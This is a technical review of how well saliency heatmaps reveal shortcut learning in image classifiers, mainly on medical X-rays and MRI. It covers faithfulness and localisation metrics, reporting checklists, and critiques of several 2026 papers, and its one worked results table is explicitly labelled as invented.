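| Saporta and colleagues | Ten findings on chest X-rays | AUROC 0.969 for support devices | IoU 0.163 and hit rate 35.7% for the same label | Thin targets on a coarse grid |
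| Zain and colleagues | Correct and wrong predictions | One network's missed findings | Saliency on the missed finding in 51.4% of cases | One dataset with coarse boxes |
| Abinash and Krishnamoorthy | Four classes of eye photograph | AUROC 0.997 for cataract | Insertion AUC 0.618, below deletion AUC 0.640 | Five images per class |
| da Silva | Three networks and five saliency methods | AUROC 0.968 to 0.987 | Correlation of 0.81 between AUROC and IoU | Only three AUROC values |
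| *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* | Three networks | ConvNeXt-Tiny classified best | Its overlap rate was 23–24%, against 78–87% for the others | Three networks and no faithfulness test |
| Fel and colleagues | 84 networks | Accuracy on ImageNet | Agreement with people fell as accuracy rose | Measures agreement with people, not faithfulness |
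| Kibria and Lafond | Two kinds of training on birds | 85.7% with labels only, 84.7% with captions first | Less saliency on the background with captions first | Mixed results for faithfulness |

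## Do heatmaps reveal a classifier that is right for the wrong reasons?

Researchers often make heatmaps to catch shortcuts, where a classifier gets the right label from the wrong evidence. Such a classifier is sometimes called a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Heatmaps have helped expose several of these classifiers, but in controlled tests they often miss a shortcut that the classifier uses or highlight one that it ignores.

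### Horses and a copyright tag

The best-known success comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 everyday photographs in 20 classes. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of many small patches of an image. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above all others. For horses, it was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. Over all 20 classes the gap was much wider, at 72.12% against 59.99%, so horses looked like a strength of the older method.

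Bach and colleagues made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the classifier's score back layer by layer, dividing it among the units according to their contributions, until every pixel has a share. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom-left corner, which contained a copyright tag.

To measure how much each classifier used an object's surroundings, they divided the average relevance per pixel outside the object's box, $\bar{R}_{\text{outside}}$, by the average inside it, $\bar{R}_{\text{inside}}$:

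$$\text{outside-inside ratio} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{outside}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{inside}}}$$

If the box covers 40% of the image and contains 30% of the relevance, the ratio is (0.70/0.60)/(0.30/0.40) = 1.56. Evenly spread relevance gives a ratio of 1 whatever the size of the box, so the ratio is easier to interpret than relevance mass accuracy.

The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier. Bach and colleagues single out boats, aeroplanes, indoor furniture and pot plants as especially high, but not horses. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, which may be why the tag did not stand out in the class's average ratio. A high ratio also doesn't prove that a classifier is faulty, because water is real but unreliable evidence of a boat. The tag did show up in individual heatmaps and in an average heatmap of the horse class, where the corner was bright.

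Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, edited pictures to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag its heatmaps had highlighted. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened that classifier's prediction of "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from car to horse.

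In the same study, people missed a shortcut that was visible in the heatmaps. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, one by one, without noticing anything wrong with how the deep network recognised aeroplanes. They then used software that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can review a few groups instead of thousands of images. This time they found that the network was partly relying on the padding added at the borders to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

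### COVID-19 and the markers on X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many research groups published models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington rebuilt a representative model from the published descriptions, varied it, and audited hundreds of versions. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes four kinds of evidence from the audit:

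| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Run the models on X-rays from other datasets | Performance dropped | Something the models use does not carry over |
| Make heatmaps | Some highlighted the lungs, others text, arrows or image corners | These features are possible shortcuts |
| Use generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse | The altered images typically fooled the original models | The altered features influence the output |
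| Swap the text markers between a positive and a negative X-ray | Performance depended on the markers | The markers influence the output |

Only one of the four tests used heatmaps, and its results were mixed. Someone who saw only the heatmaps that highlighted lungs could have concluded that the models were sound. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' own department, writes that the models relied on shortcuts rather than genuine pathology. The marker swap shows that shortcuts affected the output, but a model that also used the lungs could pass or fail that test.

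In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. When the two original hospitals were tested separately, its AUROC was only 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at the other, so ranking patients only by their hospital's average rate gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. Much of the 0.931 may therefore have come from recognising the hospital. A heatmap could reveal this if the network identifies the hospital from a metal marker, but probably not if it uses the overall contrast of the image.

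### Planting the evidence

Success stories cannot reveal how many shortcuts heatmaps miss, because nobody knows which other shortcuts the classifiers used. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, therefore built datasets in which a classifier could succeed only by using a feature they had planted:

1. Take photographs of two bird species that are hard to tell apart.
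2. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the birds can then expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, that is 50%.
3. Alter part of every image whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region.
4. Train a classifier and measure the share of absolute saliency that falls in the region where the alterations occur.

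Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$, and 70% exceeded 95% test accuracy. Each test used about 200 images, so luck cannot explain these results. Nothing outside the altered region predicts the label, so nearly all the saliency should fall inside it.

None of the five methods (input gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its saliency in regions that covered 40% of the image, where an evenly spread map would score 40%. The methods generally detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a classifier can use the absence as evidence for the negative class. As accuracy rose during training, the networks had to depend more on the planted feature, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear matching rise in saliency. SHAP was better at finding the more visible watermarks, which people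 need the least help to find.

Zhou and colleagues then raised $r$, so that the birds predicted the label to some extent again. They used the Shapley value to work out how much credit the planted region should get. For a perfect classifier, the region raises accuracy by 0.5 if it is the first source of information, and by at least $1-r$ if the classifier already has the bird. The average of these two gains, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is at least

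$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5 + 1 - r\right)}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

With $r = 0.8$, the planted region should get at least 70% of the credit, but many of the heatmaps gave it less.

The requirement that all saliency fall inside the region may be too strict for some alterations. To detect that a patch is unusually bright, for example, a network may compare it with the rest of the photograph. The surroundings would then affect the output without predicting the label, like the suppressors described earlier. This argument is weaker when a saliency method misses a watermark. The experiment also used small datasets and networks trained from scratch, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital's classifier. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before relying on a saliency method for the real model, which involves training a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that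 the method highlights it.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Zhou and colleagues knew where the planted feature was, but an auditor usually doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can help someone detect a shortcut they don't already suspect.

They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, or blurred the background. To check without heatmaps whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the shortcut. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every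 signal.

They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

| Comparison | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images, model that relies on the tag: heatmap against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
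| Tagged images, normal model: heatmap against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged images: heatmaps of the two models against each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the images contained the tag, the heatmaps of the model that relied on it highlighted it. The heatmaps of the normal model, which ignored the tag, also highlighted it, though to a lesser extent. On the dog photographs, however, the normal model's input-gradient maps resembled the tag slightly more than the other model's did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test whether the classifier uses it, but doesn't prove that it does. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had also found that some methods are more prone than others to this kind of false alarm.

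The last row of the table simulates an auditor whose images don't contain the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no warning in this case. By their own scale, however, the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar, except with guided backpropagation, so comparing them could reveal a difference. But an auditor rarely has a normal copy of the model for comparison. Even with one, a difference between the maps doesn't show which model is faulty, or that the cause is a tag missing from every image under review.

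*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. It also compares models with and without a shortcut, so a good result would show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that a person with a single model would notice it.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. For the classifier with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, with or without the warning. For the normal classifier, the median among participants who had no warning was 4 with or without heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore seem to have raised some doubt about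 the classifier with the shortcut, but they lowered its median only to the middle of the scale. The only median below 3 came from participants who had the warning and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a model uses concepts named in advance, such as "tag".

Background blur was harder still, and all four saliency methods struggled to indicate it even when the researchers knew it was there. Similar shortcuts occur in medical scans. Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, describe how brain shape can be used to classify MRI scans. In *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer’s disease MRI dataset* (2025), researchers trained identical networks on eight versions of the same scans: with and without the skull, each in greyscale and in three black-and-white forms. Black-and-white conversion removes most of the shading inside the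 brain but keeps its outline. Comparing the networks' performance therefore helps to separate the effect of shape from that of texture, whereas a heatmap that highlights the edge of the brain could reflect either.

### Can heatmaps flag errors at a new hospital?

In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested a version of the idea that if a shortcut causes errors at a new hospital, the heatmaps for those errors should look odd. They used 303,768 decisions per model from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each heatmap, they calculated "enrichment", the share of its saliency in the chest region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. An evenly spread map scores 1.

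By this measure, the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps looked sensible at all three sites, even though between 47% and 64% of its positive predictions were false alarms, depending on the site. Median enrichment for positive predictions was between 1.55 and 1.67, whether the prediction was right or wrong, and fewer than 3% of maps scored below 1. Enrichment separated correct positive predictions from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's confidence separated them better at all three sites, with AUROCs of 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

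Combining the classifier's confidence with heatmap concentration, or enrichment, did not help detect errors. At the NIH, positive predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong once confidence was taken into account, while in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. An error detector tuned at the NIH therefore did worse in Hanoi with enrichment than without it. The study tests only one summary of a heatmap, which would not catch a classifier relying on a shortcut inside the chest, such as a drain, but a clinician who only checks that the red patch is over the lungs is using much the same test.

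### Checks that need no heatmap

Researchers can look for shortcuts directly by changing the information the classifier receives. In the brain-tumour dataset used by Akter and colleagues, often called the Cheng dataset, for example, the choice of slices can reveal the type of tumour, as described earlier. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* notes that no other paper using the dataset had mentioned this problem. High accuracy on these slices was therefore weak evidence that a network could recognise a tumour.

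One check is to hide the lesion and run the existing classifier again. Li and Oluwadare's networks still classified most of the Cheng slices correctly without the tumour, but the hole left behind can reveal the tumour's size and position. Covering a rectangle of the same size in every image would remove the clue about size. Putting that rectangle in the same place each time would also remove the clue about position, but would hide more of the surrounding anatomy.

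Another check is to train a new classifier on the background alone. If it succeeds, the background offers a shortcut, but the original classifier may not use it. Zhou and colleagues found a clear example in an older benchmark of dogs and birds, where each class had its own kind of background. A network trained on those images could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both. Hiding the lesion tests whether a particular network uses such a shortcut.

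A related approach tests for one named shortcut at a time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, the property is a potential shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness affects the whole image, so a heatmap would have no obvious region to highlight.

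Researchers can also remove a shortcut from the comparison by matching patients, as the study of infant hearts did for age and sex. In the Cheng dataset, they could compare pituitary tumours only with other tumours in slices through the base of the brain, if there were enough such tumours. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases, so that recognising the hospital is less useful for classification. Matching works only for differences that someone has thought of and recorded.

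External data can expose shortcuts that nobody thought of, but a drop in performance does not identify the cause, because the new hospital may also have different patients, equipment or labelling rules. Performance can also rise for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The DenseNet tested by Chapagai and colleagues had an average AUROC over ten findings of 0.829 at the NIH and 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the labels in Hanoi were more accurate. External data also will not expose a shortcut that exists at both hospitals. If radiologists elsewhere chose slices as the builders of the Cheng dataset did, a network that relies on the surrounding anatomy would do well there too. Whole scans, or slices chosen at random, would be a harder test.

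### What a good faithfulness score rules out

On the Cheng dataset with ordinary training, Akter and colleagues' heatmaps for pituitary tumours rarely peaked inside the tumour, yet they had the best deletion AUC (0.07) and IROF score (0.91) of the three tumour types. Taken at face value, these faithfulness scores mean that the network did depend on regions outside the tumour, as one would expect if it used the surrounding anatomy.

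The scores for meningioma suggest another explanation. Meningioma had a deletion AUC of 0.69 and an insertion AUC of 0.96, so the network's confidence in it stayed high even on badly damaged slices. If the network tends to label such slices as meningioma, its confidence in a pituitary tumour will fall sharply whatever the test removes, and even a random ranking would get a good deletion score. Testing a null map would show how much of the 0.07 is due to the heatmap.

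If a heatmap clearly beats suitable null maps with several kinds of fill, the highlighted regions are probably relevant to the classifier. Unlike the weight-randomisation test, this result largely rules out the most misleading case, in which a heatmap highlights the lesion while the classifier uses only a marker elsewhere.

But a classifier may have more than one way to reach its answer. Suppose a third model in the four-region example gives a probability of 0.90 if an image contains the lesion or the marker, and 0.10 if it contains neither. A heatmap that ranks the lesion first and the marker last has an insertion AUC of 0.80, the best possible score, because restoring the lesion is enough to raise the probability to 0.90. Its deletion AUC is also 0.80, the worst possible, because the marker keeps the probability at 0.90 until the last step. A paper that reported only insertion would miss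 the shortcut. Deletion would show that this ranking is poor, but not whether the lesion or the marker should come first, because the AUC is 0.40 with the two in either order at the top. Testing the model on an image with the marker but no lesion would reveal the shortcut, because the probability would still be 0.90.

Good scores also can't rule out a shortcut inside the highlighted region, such as the tip of a chest drain in an air pocket, or one that affects the whole image, such as sharpness. They can't rule out shortcuts that are missing from the test images either. A classifier that has learned to respond to a hospital's tag can have perfectly faithful heatmaps on a thousand untagged X-rays and still misclassify a tagged one.

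## What should a paper report beside its accuracy, and what may it then claim?

A paper that shows heatmaps should also report the method used to make them and how faithful they are to the model. If it makes claims about location, it should report localisation scores too. Both faithfulness and localisation scores should be compared with the scores of null maps. Existing guidelines each cover only part of this, and authors often ignore them.

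### What the guidelines ask for

CLAIM, a checklist first published in 2020, is the best-known guideline for AI in medical imaging. The revised version, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), has 44 items and is based on two rounds of surveys that 72 experts completed. Under item 31, authors who use an explanation method should describe it, give its parameters, and explain how they validated it in their own study. For a Grad-CAM figure, the parameters would include the layer used and the output being explained. Citing the tests in the original Grad-CAM paper does not meet the validation requirement.

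Item 31 does not define validation, however, so researchers could meet it by stating that two radiologists found the heatmaps reasonable, which is a test of plausibility. Elsewhere in the same document, Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation" because it is ambiguous, and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing" for classifiers. The items on statistical uncertainty, disagreement between image annotators, and the analysis of wrong predictions would improve a heatmap study if researchers applied them to the heatmaps as well as the classifier.

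*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines 15 earlier reviews that checked 421 studies against the 2020 version. The median study met 68% of the items that applied to it. Eleven items were each missing from at least half of the studies, including item 31 and the items on statistical uncertainty and failure analysis. The share of studies that validated their heatmaps may be lower than the share credited with item 31, because the review counted partly reported items as reported, so a study could get credit for naming a method without testing it. On the other hand, some of the studies predate CLAIM, and some reviews may have marked down papers that had no heatmaps to validate.

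The US National Institute of Standards and Technology separates explanation accuracy from decision accuracy in NISTIR 8312, its report on the principles of explainable AI. This distinction supports reporting the two separately, but it does not determine which tests to run.

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, propose a standard summary sheet for each saliency method. It covers ten attributes in three groups:

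- **Methodology:** whether the method gives the same map each time, how much it depends on its settings, how much access to the model it needs, how long it takes, and how easy it is to understand.
- **Sensitivity:** whether the map changes appropriately when the input, the label or the model changes.
- **Perceptibility:** whether the map highlights only what is needed, and whether what people see in it matches the saliencies.

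Eight of the nine people interviewed had used saliency methods and had chosen them largely by popularity. The ninth, a radiologist, worried that a software vendor might leave an important setting at an unsuitable default. For example, Integrated Gradients usually uses a black baseline, which gives every black pixel a saliency of zero. If a fracture appears as a black line on an X-ray, the heatmap will mark it as unimportant however much the classifier depends on it.

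Authors would find a warning about that default in a saliency card, but the card describes a method in general and does not test the heatmaps in a particular paper. Boggust and colleagues also warn against judging a saliency method by its overlap with human outlines unless the model is known to rely on the outlined features. Authors can still use the overlap to describe where their heatmaps fall.

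*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that had introduced ways of scoring explanations without human participants, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups serving seven goals, such as fidelity (its word for faithfulness) and plausibility. Fidelity had the most metrics, but the field had no agreed way to measure it, and few metrics of any kind came with a threshold for a good score. The paper recommends using several complementary metrics, varying their settings within reason, and comparing the results with naive or random baselines. It suggests fidelity to authors who are unsure which property matters most.

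The most specific guideline is the ten-item checklist by Sarpong and Commey, which they offer as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. Items R1 to R7 specify the explanation: the model and output, what counts as a feature, the baseline, how the method treats missing features, its path or sampling scheme, its mathematical properties, and its approximation error. The last three concern evidence:

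- **R8** asks for at least one randomisation test, with either the model's weights or the training labels scrambled.
- **R9** asks for at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric. An example of the latter is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the heatmap when the input changes by no more than a set amount.
- **R10** asks authors to name the known failures that could affect their method in their setting.

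R9 does not require localisation metrics, so a paper could comply with it and still have no evidence that its heatmaps highlight the lesion. A faithfulness score also needs a null map for comparison. The checklist's worked example for an image classifier reports an insertion AUC of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 but no score for a random ranking, so readers can't tell whether the heatmap did better than chance.

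### A procedure for authors

The following steps combine these guidelines with the lessons of the experiments described earlier.

1. Write down the claim before making any heatmaps. "The classifier relies on the air pocket" and "the heatmap finds the air pocket" need different tests.
2. Choose the saliency method, layer, baseline and colour scale on tuning images, then keep them fixed for the test set. Record them along with the exact trained network and the output explained.
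3. For a claim about reliance, use at least two faithfulness metrics and at least two kinds of fill.
4. For a claim about location, use two localisation metrics if outlines exist. One can score the peak and the other the whole map, as the pointing game and relevance mass accuracy do. State any margin around the outlines and how much of the image they cover.
5. Score null maps in exactly the same way, including noise as coarse as the heatmap and a central blob. Run a weight-randomisation test too.
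6. Score the whole test set, with separate results for each class and for correct and wrong predictions.
7. Report every metric chosen in advance, including any that disagree.

Deletion and insertion both test the model on damaged images, and the damage itself can change the prediction. A paper that claims the model relies on a particular region should therefore also report how the effect of hiding that region compares with the effect of hiding an equally large region elsewhere.

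Scores for wrong predictions need to be reported separately because some don't apply and others have a different range. A false alarm has no lesion to outline, so only faithfulness can be measured. A missed lesion does have an outline, but the paper must state whether the heatmap explains the label the classifier chose or the one it missed. If the classifier gave the missed disease a probability of 0.20, deletion can lower it by at most 0.20, so averaging that image with confident detections would make the deletion AUC look better than it should.

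The number of images matters as much as the choice of metric. For a hit rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A hit rate of 50% has an interval of 28% to 72% with 20 images and 43% to 57% with 200. For deletion or insertion, authors should calculate the heatmap's lead over the null map on each image, then the interval for the average lead. This removes variation caused by some images being easier to disrupt than others. If the leads have a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval extends about 0.04 either side of the average with 160 images and about 0.31 with five. When patients have several images each, the calculation should treat the patient as the unit, for example by resampling whole patients.

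Authors should also choose the printed examples by a rule. They could sort the heatmaps by faithfulness score and print those at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, plus one false alarm and one missed case. Readers would then see typical and poor heatmaps as well as good ones.

### A results table with invented numbers

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier has an AUROC of 0.94 for pneumothorax and 0.95 for pleural effusion. In a test set with one X-ray per patient, it detects 160 of 200 pneumothoraces and 420 of 500 effusions. Its authors make Grad-CAM maps for the detected cases. They run deletion twice, once with grey squares and once with squares filled in from their surroundings. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

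| Finding and measure | Grad-CAM | Noise | Central blob | Lead over the better null map (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pneumothorax** | | | | |
| Deletion AUC, grey fill (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.14 (0.10 to 0.18) |
| Deletion AUC, filled from surroundings (lower is better) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.15) |
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) |
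| Pointing game | 22% | 6% | 2% | 16 points (9 to 23) |
| Mass accuracy | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) |
| **Pleural effusion** | | | | |
| Deletion AUC, grey fill (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) |
| Deletion AUC, filled from surroundings (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) |
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) |
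| Pointing game | 71% | 18% | 3% | 53 points (47 to 59) |
| Mass accuracy | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.24 to 0.28) |

Randomising the network's weights produces maps that have a correlation of 0.04 with the originals, so the maps depend on what the network learned.

The two findings have nearly the same AUROC but very different heatmap results. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM beats both null maps on every faithfulness metric, yet its peak lies outside the air pocket in 78% of cases. Its localisation scores are significantly better than chance, but with so many misses the paper can't claim that the heatmap finds the disease. The classifier may be relying on something else, such as chest drains, so the paper should also report whether the classifier's output falls when the drains are hidden.

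For effusion, the heatmap's peak is inside the outline in 71% of cases, but the evidence that the model relies on the highlighted area is mixed. Grad-CAM clearly beats the null maps when grey squares cover the highlighted areas and narrowly beats them on insertion, but it does not beat them when the fill comes from the surrounding pixels. That fill may have restored the white of the fluid, as can happen with ROAD, so replacing the entire effusion with normal-looking lung would be a better test.

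The paper also reports scores for heatmaps of findings that the classifier missed. The peak falls inside the outline in 18% of the 40 missed pneumothoraces and 64% of the 80 missed effusions. A clinician who sees an effusion highlighted therefore can't assume that the classifier has detected it.

### Matching claims to evidence

The next table applies these invented results to the four claims that papers make about heatmaps.

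| Claim | Evidence needed | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method highlighted this region | The settings, plus a count over the test set for any general statement | Supported | Supported |
| The model relied on this region | A clear lead over null maps with more than one fill, and a passed randomisation test | Supported | Depends on the fill |
| The region is the diseased one | Good overlap on two localisation metrics, well above the null maps | Not supported | Supported in most cases |
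| The model reasons from valid evidence | Evidence for reliance and location, plus tests for shortcuts and data from other hospitals | Not supported | Not established |

For pneumothorax, the paper could say: "The classifier's output depended on the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted, but most heatmaps peaked outside the air pocket." For effusion, it could say that the heatmap usually peaked inside the fluid, and that the evidence that the classifier relied on the highlighted region varied with the fill. Neither result would justify the claim that "the model has learned to recognise the disease".

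No fixed set of tests can prove that a model reasons from valid evidence, because there may always be a shortcut nobody has considered. Authors can list the shortcuts they tested and what they found, for example that hiding chest drains changed fewer than 2% of predictions. That statement is narrower than a claim about valid reasoning, but another research group can check it.

Faithfulness and localisation results are averages over many images, so a paper that discusses one patient's heatmap needs a test on that patient's image. Authors who have run no tests can still print a heatmap if they limit the caption to what the method highlighted and explain how they chose the example. They should leave out words such as "relies on", "localises" and "confirms".

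### Three papers from 2026

Several recent papers do report faithfulness scores beside accuracy, but they differ in how well their claims fit the scores.

Shaker, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *AOViT*, trained a transformer to sort Persian miniature paintings into five classes, with an average accuracy of 93.85% in five-fold cross-validation. They measured deletion and insertion for its Grad-CAM maps and those of three other networks:

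| Network | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOViT | 0.118 | 0.642 | 0.524 |
| VGG-19 | 0.149 | 0.561 | 0.412 |
| VGG-16 | 0.156 | 0.538 | 0.382 |
| Untuned version of the transformer | 0.182 | 0.471 | 0.289 |

Shaker and colleagues state that these scores measure faithfulness and should not be read as spatial accuracy. They could not calculate localisation scores because nobody has outlined the parts of the paintings that define each style, and they made no claim that depended on such scores. They also caution that a concentrated heatmap may not be faithful. Their approach is a good model for other papers on images without outlines.

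The scores need more context. The heatmaps came from "selected samples" in each fold, but the results section doesn't include the number of samples or the selection method. The paper also has no null map for comparison, so part of AOViT's lead may reflect how the four networks respond to damaged paintings rather than the quality of their heatmaps.

In *Automated leukemia detection from microscopic images using deep transfer learning*, Ashikuzzaman, Julhash and colleagues (2026) compared 14 networks on images of blood cells and scored the heatmaps of three. They measured more properties than most papers do, including faithfulness, localisation and the stability of LIME maps across random seeds. Average drop is usually the percentage by which the classifier's confidence falls when it is given only the highlighted part of the image. Average increase is usually the share of images for which its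 confidence rises instead.

| Network | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB1 | 12.4% | 4.1% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 91.6% |
| EfficientNetB5 | 13.1% | 4.6% | 0.76 | 0.19 | 90.3% |
| Xception | 13.7% | 4.9% | 0.74 | 0.21 | 89.5% |

Ashikuzzaman and colleagues say the medical literature treats an average drop below 15% and an insertion AUC above 0.74 as signs of a highly faithful explanation, but they cite no source for either cut-off. Both cut-offs are close to the weakest scores in their own study, and Xception's insertion AUC of 0.74 only equals the cut-off. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics have a clear threshold, so meeting these cut-offs should not count as evidence of faithfulness without a source.

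A universal cut-off for insertion AUC would be hard to justify because the chance score depends on the task. With two classes, an uninformative image may get a probability of about 0.5. If a random ranking raised the probability steadily from 0.5 to 1, its insertion AUC would be 0.75, enough to count as highly faithful. With 1,000 classes, a steady rise to 1 would start near zero and give an AUC of about 0.5.

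The leukaemia paper also does not point out that its metrics disagree. Ashikuzzaman and colleagues give EfficientNetB1 the best overall profile, but it has the worst average increase of the three networks. The differences are small and may not matter, but readers should be told about the disagreement. The high hit rates should also be compared with those of a null map, since a blood cell that fills much of the image is easy to hit by chance.

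*LightTeaNet* (Sarker, Al-Faruk et al., 2026) reports 98.14% accuracy for a small network that recognises tea leaf diseases. The network's Grad-CAM maps had an insertion AUC of 0.972 and a deletion AUC of 0.181. The abstract presents these scores as confirming that the predictions are "driven by diagnostically relevant leaf regions". Neither score uses information about where the disease is, so the claim also requires comparing the maps with outlines of the diseased areas, or at least an expert's blind assessment of what the highlighted regions contain.

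The insertion score could be high for reasons unrelated to the heatmaps. If the test starts from a blurred leaf that the network already recognises with a probability of 0.95, and the probability rises steadily to 1, any ranking will score about 0.975. Testing a null map would reveal this, because it would score about the same.

### A check on published deletion scores

Readers can sometimes spot a puzzling deletion score with simple arithmetic. Once deletion has replaced every pixel with the same fixed colour, all the images are identical. A softmax classifier's probabilities for that blank image add up to 1. Averaged over a test set with equally many images from each of $C$ classes, the probability of the correct class must therefore end at

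$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c(\text{blank}) = \frac{1}{C}$$

For the four tea leaf classes, the average deletion curve should end at 0.25. The reported deletion AUC is 0.181, which would mean that the curve spent much of its length below that end point. This can happen if the network confidently mislabels half-erased leaves, or if the curves come from only a few images or mostly from one class. The abstract does not give the number of images.

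The same question applies to the other two papers. About 32% of the leukaemia test images show normal cells. If the blank image gets a probability of 0 for leukaemia, it gets 1 for normal, so a deletion curve averaged over the whole test set can't end below about 0.32. The reported deletion AUCs are 0.18 to 0.21. For the five classes of painting, the curve would end at 0.20 if the selected samples were evenly spread across the classes, and all four networks scored below that.

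The scores could still be right, because the rule doesn't hold when the fill differs from image to image, as it does with a blur. A paper could settle the question in one line by reporting the fill, the number of images and the deletion AUC for each class.

### Objections

Many datasets have no outlines, and experts' time is expensive. Authors can follow the painting study and make no claims about location, or they can ask experts to outline a random sample. With 100 images, the confidence interval for a hit rate extends at most about 10 percentage points either way, narrow enough to distinguish heatmaps that usually mark the lesion from ones that usually miss it. At least two people should outline some of the same images, because a heatmap can't be expected to match one expert's outline better than a second expert's outline does.

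The tests take little computing time for fast methods like Grad-CAM. In the invented example, each of the 580 X-rays has one Grad-CAM map, one central blob and ten noise maps. Testing each map with two deletion curves and one insertion curve of 20 steps takes 720 runs of the classifier per X-ray, or about 418,000 in total. At 500 images a second, that would take about 14 minutes. Filling holes from their surroundings adds some time, and methods such as SHAP can take much longer to produce the heatmaps. Tests that require retraining take far more computing time, but the procedure does not need them.

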